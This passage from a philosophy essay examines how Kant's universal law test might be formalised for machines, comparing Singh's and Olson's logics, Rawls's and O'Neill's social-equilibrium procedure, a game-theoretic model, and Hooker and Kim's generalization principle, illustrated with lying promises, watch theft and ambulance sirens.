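In the other proof, Karli decides never to help anyone so that she has time for leisure. Olson assumes that everyone wants leisure and that nobody survives without help. Once everyone adopts Karli's maxim, these assumptions imply that she has willed a world in which she is dead. But she must be alive to will anything, so FULL classifies this as a contradiction in the will.

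Olson defines an act as obligatory for a purpose if omitting it for that purpose is impermissible. The system therefore derives a duty for Karli to help some people *in order to have leisure time*. This is a little odd, because Kant did not have that motive in mind.

Olson's treatment of purposes has a clearer advantage in another of his examples. A machine with a rule against causing harm would forbid a surgeon to cut into a patient unless someone had written an exception. FULL takes the purpose of the cutting into account, and surgery would still save lives if every surgeon operated. Olson does not write out a proof that FULL permits the surgery, and permissions are harder to prove than prohibitions. A machine can forbid a maxim once it finds one contradiction, but to permit one it must establish that no contradiction follows, and no program can settle that question in every case for a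 logic this expressive.

### What people supply and what the machine deduces

The table sets out the intended arguments about lying, leaving aside the assumptions that Isabelle did not need.

| | Singh | Olson |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the maxim | Circumstances, act and goal | Act and purpose |
| Who lies in the universalized world | Everyone, because the circumstances hold everywhere | Everyone who wants travel money |
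| When belief ends | When everyone utters the same falsehood | When anyone makes a false promise |
| What the machine deduces | The liar's goal fails, so the maxim is prohibited | The promise does not cause the purpose, so the agent wills a contradiction |

People also have to describe the act, and a bad description can invalidate the rest of the test. Olson points out that someone could accurately describe the murder of Jan as "Karli destroys a collection of cells", and that the maxim might then pass. Singh imagines a program that would translate real situations into maxims, but leaves others to build it.

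The machine makes a small contribution. It makes the supposition that everyone acts on the maxim precise, derives consequences without skipping steps, and can expose inconsistencies, as it did with Singh's breakfast maxim. But neither machine provides new information about lenders. In each case an axiom specifies when lenders stop believing, and the machine derives what this means for the liar, so a valid proof can give a wrong verdict if the axiom is false.

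Singh says her axiom is so well accepted that most philosophers do not bother to justify it. That is fair for the case she describes, in which literally everyone tells the same lie. Olson's B3 cannot be defended this way, because people make false promises every day and others still lend.

### Occasional breaches

Promising survives an occasional breach. Olson credits this point to Powers (2006) and accepts that his own logic cannot express it. With the standard quantifiers of logic, "all" and "some", a designer can say that belief ends when all promises are false or when some are. Singh's axiom takes the first form, so it does not apply if even one person stays honest. Olson's takes the second, so one liar ruins promising for everyone. People's beliefs about real practices fall somewhere in between.

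Powers had suggested other kinds of logic. *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, reprinted in a collection (Powers, 2011), considers three ways for a machine to apply Kant's formula. The machine could deduce actions directly from facts. It could use commonsense reasoning with a nonmonotonic logic, in which a new fact can cancel an earlier conclusion. Or it could treat moral deliberation as something like belief revision, the process of deciding which beliefs to give up when they conflict.

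Nonmonotonic logic suits promises fairly well. A lender might believe a borrower because borrowers normally repay, then learn that he cheated his last three lenders. She withdraws her conclusion about him but keeps the general rule. In Olson's system she would have to stop believing everyone. The essay's references include the logic for default reasoning that Raymond Reiter designed in 1980 to handle rules about what is normally true.

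Singh says that her choice of logic meets Powers's concern because obligations in it can change with the context. This lets the machine withdraw an obligation when circumstances change, but the convention of trust remains an ordinary statement about everyone, with no room for exceptions.

Olson plans to add generalized quantifiers such as "few" and "most". A designer could then write an axiom that if most needy borrowers make false promises, few lenders believe them. This axiom would be far more plausible than either existing one, and a single lie would no longer be enough to complete the proof. But the designer would still have to know whether the axiom was true.

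## Collapse predicted from how a society would settle

Singh's and Olson's axioms reduce the process by which lenders lose money and grow wary to a single line. John Rawls and Onora O'Neill restore this process to Kant's test. On their view, the universalized world is a society whose members respond to one another, and describing it means predicting the effects of everyone adopting the maxim.

### Rawls's procedure

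Rawls (2000), in *Lectures on the History of Moral Philosophy*, sets out a four-step procedure that he had already presented in "Themes in Kant's Moral Philosophy" (1989). Apart from minor variations, he takes it from O'Neill's *Acting on Principle* (1975). As in the other versions, a person states the maxim, extends it to everyone and treats the result as a law of nature, so that everyone always acts this way, as if by instinct. Rawls's fourth step differs in that the person adds this law to the existing laws of nature and works out what the world would be like after the effects had run their course.

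Rawls calls the world at the fourth step the "adjusted social world". He assumes that it has an equilibrium whose relevant features people can figure out. Society reaches this equilibrium after people have learned that everyone has adopted the maxim and have adjusted to it. A person may act on his maxim only if he can intend to act on it as a member of that society and can will that the society exist.

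Once society has settled after everyone adopts the borrower's maxim, nobody can make a deceitful promise. Rational people intend only what they have reason to believe they can do, so the borrower cannot intend to act on his maxim there. This account, like the logical reading, finds the problem in the act itself rather than in its purpose. But Rawls derives the impossibility from a prediction about how people would behave, whereas the conceptual argument tried to derive it from the meaning of "promise".

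Rawls also resolves a puzzle about the imagined law, under which everyone in need seemed to make false promises in a world where nobody can make any. He replies that the law is psychological, so everyone in need *tries* to make a false promise, but other laws may prevent them from succeeding.

Rawls calls it "a serious misconception" to treat the procedure as an algorithm that produces correct judgements more or less mechanically. A person needs some moral sensibility even to notice that a lying promise raises a moral question. The procedure is meant as a rational reconstruction of the thinking behind a decision, as *Is the Categorical Imperative Self-Refuting?* explains of a similar one, so a person doesn't have to run through the steps each time he acts. To have a machine carry out the fourth step, someone would have to spell out much that people leave to judgement.

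### Why the borrower has to answer for the results

In *Acting on Principle*, O'Neill requires an agent who wills the universal version of his maxim to take into account the normal, predictable results of everyone's succeeding with it. On her view, the borrower cannot set aside how lenders would respond by saying that he willed only the lying.

Ordinary plans include their predictable effects, so a man who intends to drive across a desert has to accept that his car will use petrol. Likewise, if every needy borrower lies successfully, every lender who trusted one loses money, and lenders will predictably become less trusting. The borrower has to count this distrust as part of what he wills, even though it will make his own lie fail.

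Her requirement also limits what the forecast can include. The borrower may not assume that a rich stranger would pay off everybody's debts, so that lenders never noticed the lying, because this is neither a normal nor a predictable result of universal lying.

### The first week

Suppose everyone in a town adopts the false-promise maxim on the same day. Lenders still trust borrowers at first, so the lie works until the first loans fall due, perhaps a year later. Even then, a lender who has made only one loan may blame his loss on bad luck. If the forecast covers only the first week, false promising appears to survive universal adoption.

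Rawls notes that if the law applied only from now on, the agent might get rich by deceit before society reached its equilibrium. He therefore adds a "perpetuity condition", which requires us to imagine the equilibrium as if it had always existed and always would. He thinks this is what Kant had in mind, since the people in Kant's example laugh at the false promise right away.

But time makes no difference if lenders never learn what borrowers are doing. Rawls assumes, as a law of nature, that people learn from experience and remember the past. The new law then becomes public knowledge, so that everyone knows of it, knows that others know, and so on. He calls this the "publicity condition".

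It matters that people know what others know. A lender who knew that borrowers were lying but thought other lenders had not found out might still lend, hoping to sell the debt to one of them.

Sesardić (2020), in *Kant Can't Get No . . . Contradiction*, doubts that everyone would find out how dishonest people were. He suspects that there is no law of nature that everybody knows. Children in the universalized world would need time to learn that adults were dishonest. Some adults will believe almost anything, and a liar needs only one such person to get a loan. Sesardić mentions people who were ready to sell all they owned because a Chicago housewife said a flying saucer would save them from the end of the world.

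As a forecast, this seems more plausible than universal knowledge. New children arrive every year, so the settled state would probably contain a little trust rather than none. Rawls, however, does not offer the publicity condition purely as a forecast. He grants that people do not know all the laws of nature, but thinks it appropriate to assume that they know the ones that come from maxims, because Kant regards acceptable moral precepts as public rules of a community. This is a reasonable defence, but it stipulates one important feature of the universalized world, so a machine that predicted how news spreads among lenders would be answering a different question.

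The perpetuity condition is also hard to reconcile with learning from experience. If lenders have always refused needy borrowers, no such borrower has ever cheated them, so they have no losses to learn from. Perhaps Rawls means that we should work out where society would settle as people learn, and then imagine that state as permanent.

He also assumes that society settles. But a town's lenders might repeatedly stop lending, forget why after a generation, and start again. A false promise would then work in some years and not in others, and the procedure would give no verdict.

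### What stays the same

The fourth step adds a law of nature to the existing ones, which stay as they are. For Rawls, these include the fact that people have memories. Courts and the custom of taking collateral, which is property that a borrower forfeits if he fails to repay, are not laws of nature, so they might change once everyone adopted the maxim. Whether the lie would still work depends a good deal on how they changed.

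Sesardić points out that a lender may lend to a man he does not trust at all if he has solid evidence of the promise and expects a court to enforce it. Some lenders already make a business of lending to people they do not trust, and not all of them rely on courts. Sesardić adds in a footnote that fear of punishment could sustain a legal system without much trust, so courts need not collapse as well, even though judges and officials also make promises.

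Whether the lie works in a town with good courts depends on what the borrower wants. It works if he just wants cash by Friday, but fails if he wants to keep the money, because a court will later make him repay. A lender who holds the borrower's gold watch as collateral may well hand over the money, but because of the watch and not the promise. Rawls gives the purpose of the deceitful promise only as the borrower's "own personal advantage", which is too vague to decide these cases.

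The aim, whatever it is, has to stay the same while everything else adjusts. In a town where nobody lent money, the borrower might give up on loans and look for work. But if his aim could change along with the lenders' behaviour, he might end up wanting only what he could get, and then no maxim would defeat its purpose.

Rawls adds a rule for deciding whether a person can *will* the settled society, which is the question that matters for the man who never helps anyone. He thinks Kant's test, as stated, is too strong. The man cannot will a society without help, because he will sometimes need it. But any duty to help will sometimes stop people from doing what they very much want to do, so by the same reasoning they could not will a society with such a duty either.

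His solution, which he admits goes beyond Kant's text, is to ask which society would secure people's "true human needs". These include food, rest, education and the conditions for developing a conscience. The person must compare the societies as if he did not know his place in any of them, and without relying on his particular ends or circumstances. A nobleman in a society of nobles and serfs could not, for instance, choose a rule of mutual aid for nobles only.

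This requires a much larger forecast than the lying promise does. The person has to estimate how a whole society would meet its members' needs over time, not just whether one kind of act would remain possible.

### Acting on a maxim, accepting it and being permitted to act on it

"What if everybody did that?" can mean several things, which lead to different forecasts. Derek Parfit distinguishes these meanings in the first volume of *On What Matters* (2011).

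The test has to suppose that everyone acts on the maxim when the circumstances arise. Parfit sees that the more literal supposition, that everyone acts on the maxim, cannot be quite right, because people without children cannot act on a maxim of caring for their children, and this is no objection to the maxim. For example, if thirty of a town's hundred borrowers are desperate for money and everyone acts on the false-promise maxim when the circumstances arise, those thirty lie.

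If everyone *accepts* the maxim and acts on it when they can, the same thirty lie this year, but the other seventy are ready to lie as soon as they need money. This gives lenders more reason for suspicion, because a borrower who has always repaid may never have been desperate. But we can't always predict how many people will lie from the fact that everyone accepts a maxim. Sesardić thinks the borrower's maxim should be to make a false promise when he is in need *and it is in his interest*. People who accepted that maxim would still keep many of their promises, for example because they had well-paid jobs that depended on a reputation for honesty.

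Finally, everyone might be *permitted* to act on the maxim. Some of the thirty would then lie, and others would keep their word out of habit or because they liked the lender. The permission would have no effect if nobody knew of it, so a forecast has to take into account what people believe is permissible. In one version of the test that Parfit examines, a maxim fails if nobody could successfully act on it once everyone accepted it and acted on it, or once everyone believed that acting on it was permissible.

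Prediction is hardest when the test supposes only that everyone is permitted to act on the maxim, because the forecaster must first predict how many people would do so. Rawls avoids this step by treating the maxim as a law of nature, under which everyone in the relevant circumstances at least tries to act on it.

### Universal adoption as a game

Game theory is an obvious tool when the success of one person's act depends on what others do. Braham and van Hees presented a game-theoretic framework in *Constructing the Formula of Universal Law* (Braham and van Hees, 2012) and published it in the journal *Erkenntnis* (Van Hees and Braham, 2015). They objected that earlier work had not examined the formula's formal structure systematically.

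The framework contains a set of possible worlds. In each world people play a game: each person chooses a strategy, and everyone's choices together produce an outcome. A maxim specifies, for each world *w*, which strategies a person intends to use and which outcomes he intends to bring about. The two tests use the following sets:

- M_w contains the combinations of strategies in which everyone acts on the maxim, or on its counterpart for that person.
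- D_w contains the combinations that people can carry out together.
- A_w contains the outcomes that the agent intends.

A maxim contains a contradiction in conception if, in some world, M_w and D_w have no combination in common (D_w ∩ M_w = ∅). In that world, it is impossible for everyone to act on the maxim. A maxim that passes this test contains a contradiction in the will if, in some world, every combination in both sets produces an outcome outside A_w. Everyone can then act on the maxim, but the agent cannot get what he wants if they do. Braham and van Hees identify this second failure with Korsgaard's practical contradiction, although she applies the idea to both tests.

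Braham and van Hees borrow an example from the philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who imagined a man so independent that he would rather endure any hardship than accept help. Such a man might happily adopt a maxim of never helping anyone. Braham and van Hees treat his maxim as "completely enforceable", meaning that in every world his own action guarantees the outcome he intends, whatever other people do. A maxim of this kind contains no contradiction in the will, because in any combination of actions where everyone acts on it, the man's own action guarantees his outcome, so the outcome lies in A_w. The maxim therefore passes as long as everyone can act on it together.

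Rawls discusses the same man and rules him out in advance, because nobody deciding whether to will a society is allowed to assume that he is one of Sidgwick's strong men. A modeller could get a similar result by adding a world in which the man is ill and still wants to live but cannot survive without help. His maxim is then no longer completely enforceable, and it defeats his purpose in that world. So the verdict depends on which worlds the modeller includes.

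A small lending game shows that the modeller also has to build the collapse into the model. Suppose one borrower needs money and one lender does not. The maxim requires the borrower to lie but leaves the lender free to lend or refuse. There is a contradiction in the will only if the borrower fails in every possible combination of actions. If both combinations are possible, the maxim passes, because the borrower gets his money in one of them. To reach Kant's verdict, the modeller must rule out the combination in which the lender knows about the lie and lends anyway. Braham and van Hees list Kant's example as a contradiction in conception, and to get that result the modeller must also specify that a promise the lender refuses does not count as a promise.

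The definitions therefore check only whether some combination of choices would give the agent what he wants in each world, without forecasting what people would do. This makes the test lenient. For example, Braham and van Hees prove that a version of ethical egoism passes. The egoist plays his part in an equilibrium, typically a set of choices in which nobody would gain by changing only their own, and intends whatever outcomes the game's equilibria produce. Universal egoism cannot frustrate his aim, because his aim changes to match the predicted outcomes.

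They consider several responses to such results. Perhaps their version of the test is too weak, or the troublesome maxims really contain a contradiction in conception, or Kant's test does not do what he wanted. Van Hees and Braham suggest moving to "comprehensive Kantianism", which applies the formula to whole systems of maxims instead of one maxim at a time.

### Does duty then depend on sociology?

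Kant wanted the moral law to bind every rational being, whatever the facts of human nature. But if lying promises are wrong because of how lenders would react, the duty not to make them seems to depend on social facts. A study of lenders might then overturn that duty. Worse, the duty might hold only in towns where news travels fast.

Rawls replies that the objection fails to distinguish the moral law, the categorical imperative and the procedure for applying it. The moral law holds for all reasonable beings, including God and the angels. The categorical imperative applies only to finite beings with needs, who experience that law as a constraint. The four-step procedure adapts the imperative to the normal conditions of human life. Facts about lenders are part of those conditions, so a discovery about them could change what the law requires of us without changing the law itself.

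This protects the moral law, but particular duties still depend on facts. Among beings who forgot everything overnight, lenders would never learn to distrust promises, and false promising might pass the test. Rawls can accept this because he is asking about people in normal conditions, who do remember. Because he relies only on such general facts, he also avoids giving neighbouring towns different duties. But general facts may not determine where a society settles. People with ordinary memories might respond to universal lying by refusing to lend, taking collateral or building better courts, and a false promise would not work equally well in all three cases.

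John Stuart Mill objected instead that Kant never finds a contradiction in universal immorality, and shows only that nobody would choose its consequences. Korsgaard replies that one could turn this into a contradiction by defining a rational being as someone opposed to bad consequences. But she says the argument would then be circular, because Kant is trying to establish a connection between rationality and morality and so cannot assume one.

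In the case of the lying promise, Rawls and O'Neill predict the results to find out whether the borrower could still carry out his plan. Whether anyone would dislike those results does not matter, so forecasting alone does not make the test the one Mill describes. Mill's description is closer to Rawls's treatment of the man who never helps, where the choice between two societies depends on the overall consequences for human needs.

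Rawls also has people add the new law to the laws of nature "as these are understood by us" and think through the effects as best they can. A person who misunderstands lenders could therefore follow every step carefully and still predict the wrong settled state.

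## Verdicts relative to what the agent can rationally believe

An agent can forecast the settled state carefully, from good evidence, and still get it wrong. John Hooker and Tae Wan Kim of Carnegie Mellon University propose a test for machines, the generalization principle, under which this mistake need not count against the agent. The principle requires the agent to be rational in believing that its reasons for acting are consistent with everyone who has those reasons acting the same way, but the belief does not have to be true.

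They apply the principle to what they call an action plan, which has the form "if these reasons apply, do this". An action plan corresponds roughly to a maxim, with both the purpose and the circumstances listed among the reasons. The form suits machines because programmers already write many instructions as if-then rules.

### Why belief comes into it

The argument begins with the difference between acting and merely behaving. A mosquito bites because of its chemistry and biology, without deliberating. When a man holds his breath to stop his hiccups, his behavior also has causes in his brain, but he is acting because he has a reason. Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, hold that the reason need not be good, but must be coherent enough to explain what he did.

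They add a premise that they call the universality of reason. If I take certain reasons to justify my act, I must take them to justify the same act for anyone to whom they apply. Consider a man who lies because it is convenient to deceive people. According to Hooker and Kim, he thereby adopts lying for convenience as a policy for everyone. But he has to believe that nobody would be deceived under that policy, so his reason for lying would disappear. He both adopts the policy and rejects it, and contradictory reasons explain nothing. (The argument does not predict that anyone will copy him.)

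This is why the test refers to belief. Whether a man's reasons are consistent depends on what he thinks and what he ought to infer from it, so a fact about lenders that he could not have discovered cannot make his reasons contradict each other. But a test that used his actual beliefs would be too weak, because a thief could pass it by persuading himself that shopkeepers never react to theft. Requiring *rational* belief excludes that thief without requiring anyone to know what they could not discover. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019), an earlier version of a paper by Kim, Hooker and Thomas Donaldson, applies similar reasoning to a duty to maximize utility, arguing that a choice should not be wrong simply because rational beliefs about its consequences turn out to be incorrect.

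The weak step is from justification to policy. A chess player can admit that her reasons for attacking would also justify her opponent in attacking, without adopting a policy that he attack her. The conclusion is also hard to accept. In *Doing Ethics with Our Brains*, Hooker says that a person whose reasons fail the test is not acting at all, and compares his behaviour to a twitch. Yet a thief can usually explain why he took the watch. Kleingeld's account avoids this difficulty because it does not require the liar's own reasons to be contradictory. Someone could therefore use Hooker and Kim's test while rejecting their argument for it.

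### The formula

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, call an action plan generalizable if and only if

◇ₐP(∀x(C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a))

The symbols have these meanings:

- *a* is the agent whose plan is under test, and *x* stands for any agent.
- C(a) combines all of *a*'s reasons, so it is true only if every one of them holds.
- A(a) means that *a* does the act.
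- C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x) means that *x* takes the reasons C to justify the act A.
- ∀x means "for every *x*", so the first part of the formula gives everyone the same plan.
- ∧ means "and".
- P(S) means that S is physically possible.
- ◇ₐS means that *a* can rationally believe S, or in other words that rationality does not require *a* to deny S.

The outer brackets describe a world in which everyone has the plan, *a*'s reasons still hold, and *a* acts on them. The plan passes if *a* can rationally believe that such a world is physically possible.

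The arrow is not the "if ... then" of ordinary logic. If it were, A(a) would follow from the other two parts and be redundant. In the formula, everyone accepts the plan, and Kim and colleagues add in prose that everyone also acts on it when the reasons apply.

To be ethical, a plan must pass the universalization test, maximize utility, and respect other people's autonomy. Kim and colleagues do not claim that this list of conditions is complete.

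They use the notation of modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity, but don't supply rules of proof. So although the formula specifies precisely what someone has to find out, nobody can run it through a theorem prover, as Singh did with hers.

### Stealing a watch

A customer in a department store sees watches in an open case, with no guards or cameras, and takes one. He has two reasons: he would like an item on display in the shop (C₁), and he can get away with stealing it (C₂). He would not steal for either reason alone. Hooker and Kim expect that if everyone with these reasons stole, the shop would put its watches under glass and install a security system. The customer would still want a watch, but he could not get away with taking one, so C₂ would be false. They conclude that the theft fails the test.

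Olson asks whether the act would be an effective means to its purpose. The test here requires every reason for the act to still hold when everyone adopts the maxim, including reasons that are not purposes. Korsgaard refused to assume that a murderer wants to get away with it. Likewise, in the watch case, the hope of getting away with it counts only because this thief would not steal without it. A thief who did not mind being caught would have a different plan.

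Some cases do not require an exact forecast. Hooker imagines a student who cheats on an exam because he can get away with it and the grade will help him find a good job. If everyone with those reasons cheated, either cheating would become general and grades would be meaningless, or the school would crack down. The student does not need to know which, because each outcome removes one of his reasons. This is an advantage over Rawls's procedure, which works only if society settles into a state that people can figure out, but the advantage disappears if some plausible outcome leaves all his reasons in place.

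The principle can also permit a lie. In the 1940s Anne Frank and her family hid from the Nazis in an Amsterdam office building, and people who worked there told the police that they did not know where the family was. If everyone with this reason to lie did so, the police would probably stop believing such answers, but Hooker points out that they would know no more than before. The workers lied to withhold information, and they could do that without being believed. Korsgaard's defence of lying to the murderer relied instead on the murderer believing the lie.

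### The ambulance siren

A person could evade the test by describing his plan so narrowly that universal adoption would change almost nothing. For example, John Doe could adopt the maxim of lying whenever one's name is John Doe. Hooker and Kim respond that a plan must be as general as the agent's real reasons.

Hooker and Kim give the example of an ambulance driver who is late for an appointment with his boss. Traffic is heavy and there is no medical emergency, but he uses his siren and lights because he can get away with it. They say this plan would pass the test if it were his real one. Ambulance drivers are seldom late to see the boss in heavy traffic, so he could rationally believe that he would still get away with it if they all used their sirens on those occasions.

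But suppose he would do the same if engine trouble made him late to collect his children from day care. Then the boss and the traffic are not essential to his reasoning. His real reasons are that being on time is important, that he will be late without the siren, and that he can get away with using it. If every ambulance driver acted on these reasons, the city would crack down and monitor its drivers. The general plan therefore fails, and the driver cannot change that verdict by citing only the narrow plan.

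Hooker and Kim give a similar example in which the designer of a self-driving ambulance writes a separate instruction for each route and time of day, such as one for non-emergency patients travelling from X to Y between 9 and 10 am. Each instruction turns on the siren if this would save time. Any one of them would pass the universalization test, because it applies too rarely to affect how other drivers behave. But they all come from a single plan to use the siren whenever it saves time. If every ambulance followed that plan, other drivers would ignore sirens, and the siren would no longer save time.

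This is a better answer to the John Doe problem than a list of irrelevant circumstances, because it depends on what the agent would do if the circumstances changed. It works less well when the agent's real reasons are peculiar. A driver who really would misuse the siren only for his boss has the narrow plan, so he passes the test, and it is hard to see why his odd scruple should excuse him.

People must also identify the real plan. Hooker and Kim suggest that when a neural network decides whether to use the siren, the plan may simply be to do whatever a network with a certain design and training indicates. The designer must then work out what would happen if all ambulances followed that network. Hooker and Kim admit this could be difficult because networks are not transparent.

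Powers considered nonmonotonic logic for Kantian machines, but Hooker thinks it is unnecessary if reasons are stated fully. In a position paper in *Integrating Reasoning Systems for Trustworthy AI* (Nerode and Liu 2024), he argues that apparent exceptions to an ethical rule are judgements about context, which the plan's reasons already include. He also argues that nonmonotonic logic describes how someone reasons, whereas the formula only has to state the outcome. This seems right about exceptions to the plan. Predicting how lenders would respond may still require rules that allow exceptions, but Hooker leaves that prediction to observation.

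### What ethics supplies and what observation supplies

Substituting a particular plan into the formula produces what Kim and colleagues call a test proposition. For the watch, the proposition is that the thief can rationally believe it physically possible for everyone to have his plan while he still wants the watch, can get away with stealing it, and steals it. The theft is permissible only if this proposition is true. That requirement comes from ethics, but observation provides evidence about whether the proposition is true. Kim and colleagues suggest asking shop owners how they would react if theft became widespread. For the siren, the useful evidence would be whether drivers would ignore ambulances that used their sirens on every trip.

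Singh and Olson entered the corresponding facts by hand as axioms, relying on common sense, whereas this proposal relies on observation. The proposal also limits what observation can decide. A survey finding that most people steal would not show that stealing is permissible, because the survey bears only on whether the thief's reasons could survive.

In Hooker's position paper, a separate system uses machine learning to evaluate the test propositions offline, and the software that drives the ambulance contains only rules for action. Kim and colleagues think generating the propositions automatically would be fairly straightforward, since each comes from putting a plan's reasons and act into a fixed pattern. Gathering evidence about an imaginary world is likely to be harder.

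The choice of evidence also matters. In *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018) propose a poll on whether a person could get away with stealing unguarded goods if everyone did so. They concede that common opinion can be irrational, but suggest that it might serve as a "first approximation of rational belief". Such a poll shows what the public expects shops to do, and the public could be wrong. A survey of shop owners would provide different evidence, because they would be the ones buying glass cases to protect their goods. They know what the cases cost, though they can also be wrong about their own future behaviour.

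The test proposition is about what the agent can rationally believe, so neither survey establishes it directly. Suppose a survey of shop owners exists but the thief could not have known of it. We could learn from it how shops would react, but it would not change what was rational for him to believe. The survey settles the verdict only if it counts as part of his evidence.

### Whose beliefs count when a machine acts

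Hooker and Kim treat the human programmer as the agent. A machine may follow internal rules without constant supervision, but they do not regard it as autonomous in the sense that would give it obligations of its own. They ask whether a human could ethically give it those rules, and the answer depends on what the programmer can rationally believe. Kim and colleagues likewise treat the ambulance driver as the agent or, if the ambulance drives itself, the designer of its software.

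The ambulance uses its sensors and maps to judge whether the siren would save time on this trip, while the designer uses her own evidence to judge whether sirens would still save time if every ambulance used them this way. She may have made that forecast years earlier, and the ambulance might since have recorded thousands of drivers ignoring its siren. If only the evidence she had when she wrote the rule counts, it was permissible for her to install it. That doesn't settle whether she may leave it running, and by then she ought to look at the records.

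Hooker and Kim would leave the whole task to a fully autonomous machine. It would have to form its own plans, gather beliefs about the facts, assess whether those beliefs were rational, and carry out the thought experiment about sirens itself.

In Parfit's terms, the view is closer to evidence-relative than to belief-relative judgement. If a designer's traffic studies all misleadingly show that drivers would keep yielding to overused sirens, her siren rule passes. If the studies show the opposite and she misreads them, the rule fails, even if her belief is sincere. On a fact-relative view, the rule would fail in both cases. Hooker's position paper makes the classification easier, because it uses ◇S to mean that it is rational to believe S "given available evidence".

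The fit is not exact, because for Parfit an evidence-relative verdict depends on what the evidence strongly supports, whereas ◇ₐ requires only that rationality not oblige the agent to *deny* something. The two differ when evidence is thin. A designer who knows nothing about how drivers respond to sirens may not be obliged to deny that they would keep yielding, so her ignorance makes the test easier to pass. A stricter principle could require positive grounds for thinking that the reasons would survive.

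### Does the watch theft really fail?

The formula also contains P, which requires only physical possibility. This requirement is so weak that the formula, read literally, permits the theft. No law of physics makes a shop buy a glass case. Suppose that a hundred shop owners answer the survey and all but one say they would lock up their watches. The thief can then rationally believe it possible that everyone adopts his plan and he still gets away with a watch, by going to the remaining owner's shop. Even if every owner bought a case, somebody might forget to lock one.

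Kim and colleagues rely on an improbable possibility in another example, which counts against reading "physically possible" as excluding such remote chances. In *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, they describe a pedestrian who dashes in front of a fast-moving car while a second car follows closely behind. If the first driver brakes hard, the second car may hit his car. If he does not brake, they say, he is certain to kill or seriously injure the pedestrian.

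Kim and colleagues decide the case with their principle of autonomy, under which an agent's plan must not conflict with the ethical plans of others. Both the pedestrian and the second driver have plans that an injury would ruin. Braking satisfies the principle, they argue, because the first driver can rationally believe it possible that the second car will not hit him, "even if this is improbable". Not braking violates it because he cannot rationally believe that the pedestrian will escape. They conclude that he should brake, and they see little point in surveying drivers' opinions because the answer depends on physics.

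The autonomy test uses the same two operators, ◇ₐ and P, as the generalization test, so if an improbable escape is enough for the driver who brakes, it should also be enough for the thief.

Deleting P would not repair the formula, because the thief would then have to believe that everyone *actually* has his plan. He knows this is false, and almost any plan that was not already universal would fail the test. Kim and colleagues' prose suggests a better remedy. They write that the thief cannot rationally believe he *would* get away with stealing if everyone stole, and this is a much stronger claim than that he could not.

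A probability threshold would be one way to express this. A plan would pass only if the agent's evidence made it likely enough that his reasons would still hold after everyone had adopted the plan. Suppose the thief has a 95 per cent chance of getting away with it now and would have a 5 per cent chance if everyone stole. With a threshold of one half, his plan fails, and the careless shop owner is no longer enough for it to pass. The driver's narrow siren plan still passes because his chances would hardly change. The test would need an estimate, based on observation, of how likely the reasons are to still hold, so it would matter how many shop owners said they would buy glass cases.

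The same threshold would leave the driver with no permissible option if the second car were 70 per cent likely to hit the first, because braking would then fail the autonomy test as well. The duty to maximize utility could not decide between the options, because Kim and colleagues compare a plan only with alternatives that have passed the other two tests. They could keep mere possibility as the standard for the autonomy test and use a threshold for the generalization test, but they would need to explain the difference.

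Perhaps the explanation is that the thief acts on the belief that he *can* get away with it, and a faint chance would not have been enough to persuade him. The threshold would then be whatever chance of success he required before he would steal. A cautious thief who required a 90% chance would fail the test, but a reckless one who required only 1% would pass, because he would still have a 5% chance if everyone stole.

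## Verdicts relative to the facts, and the dispute over mistaken agents

Hooker and Kim's principle permits an ambulance designer to install her siren rule if all her traffic studies were misleading, but the fact-relative view does not. She made an honest mistake about whether she was permitted to install the rule, and perhaps nobody should blame her for it.

### The case for judging by the facts

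"What if everybody did that?" seems to be a question about what people would do. If one designer predicts that drivers would ignore the sirens and another predicts that they would yield, the two seem to disagree about whether the siren rule is permissible. But if the verdict depends on what each designer believes, each can be right about her own case, and they don't disagree about permissibility after all.

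People also ask for advice because their beliefs may be wrong. The designer might ask a colleague who has seen a better study whether she may install the rule. If the answer depended only on her beliefs, he could find out what she believed and tell her to go ahead. A useful colleague would tell her that drivers would stop yielding and that she should leave the rule out.

A defender of evidence-relative verdicts can reply that the colleague changes her evidence by telling her about the study, so the rule is impermissible from then on. This gives the right result after the conversation, but she wanted to know whether the rule was permissible when she asked, and on this account it was permissible until he spoke. The defender could instead judge the rule by the colleague's evidence. The Philosophers' Magazine lists a similar question we might ask about an act, which is whether it would be wrong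 given what *we* know, even if the agent doesn't know it. But the colleague may be wrong too, and would then need advice from somebody better informed. It is hard to see a reason to stop at any adviser's evidence rather than judge by the facts.

Hooker and Kim themselves let the facts decide whether a bystander violates someone's autonomy. In their example, a person plans to cross the street as soon as no cars are coming. A bystander who grabs her arm while the road is clear violates her autonomy. If a car is coming that she has not noticed, he may pull her back, because she never planned to cross in front of a car. Whether he interferes with her plan therefore depends on whether a car is coming, not on whether she believes one is. Hooker and Kim could say that judging the bystander's conduct is a separate question from judging her own choice, but they would then need to explain why the facts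 settle only the first.

Excuses provide another argument. The Philosophers' Magazine describes a kind person who lets a baby keep a piece of candy, not knowing that it contains poison. We would excuse him, but people need excuses only for things they should not have done, which suggests that leaving the baby with the candy was wrong. This argument is weaker than the one about advice, since in excusing him we might just mean that he did nothing wrong and that the result was terrible.

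Derek Parfit would take even more of the agent's psychology out of the test. In *Responses* (2017), he says that Kant's formula should not appeal to maxims in the wide sense that covers policies, because whether an act is contrary to duty cannot depend on the policy behind it. A shopkeeper whose policy is to do whatever pays best may give correct change because cheating would lose him customers. His policy is bad, but he has no duty to give the wrong change. This argument is only about policies, so someone could accept it and still judge forecasts by the agent's evidence.

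### Is there a fact about the universalized world?

Nobody will observe a world in which every needy borrower makes false promises. A fact-relative verdict therefore requires a true counterfactual, a statement about what would happen in a hypothetical situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) writes A > C for "if A were the case, C would be the case". Let U be "every needy borrower makes false promises" and K be "lenders stop accepting promises". If U > K is true, the borrower's maxim fails.

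In 1947 the philosopher Nelson Goodman pointed out that such statements rely on many unstated assumptions. "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" assumes that there was oxygen in the room, that the match was dry, and so on. We cannot also assume everything else that is actually true, because one such truth is that the match did not light. Goodman proposed keeping only the facts that are "cotenable" with striking the match. But to identify those facts, we apparently have to know what would still be true if somebody struck it, which is another counterfactual.

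The same difficulty arises with lenders. If we hold fixed their trust in needy borrowers, promising automatically survives even when everyone lies, but we can't predict anything if we hold nothing fixed.

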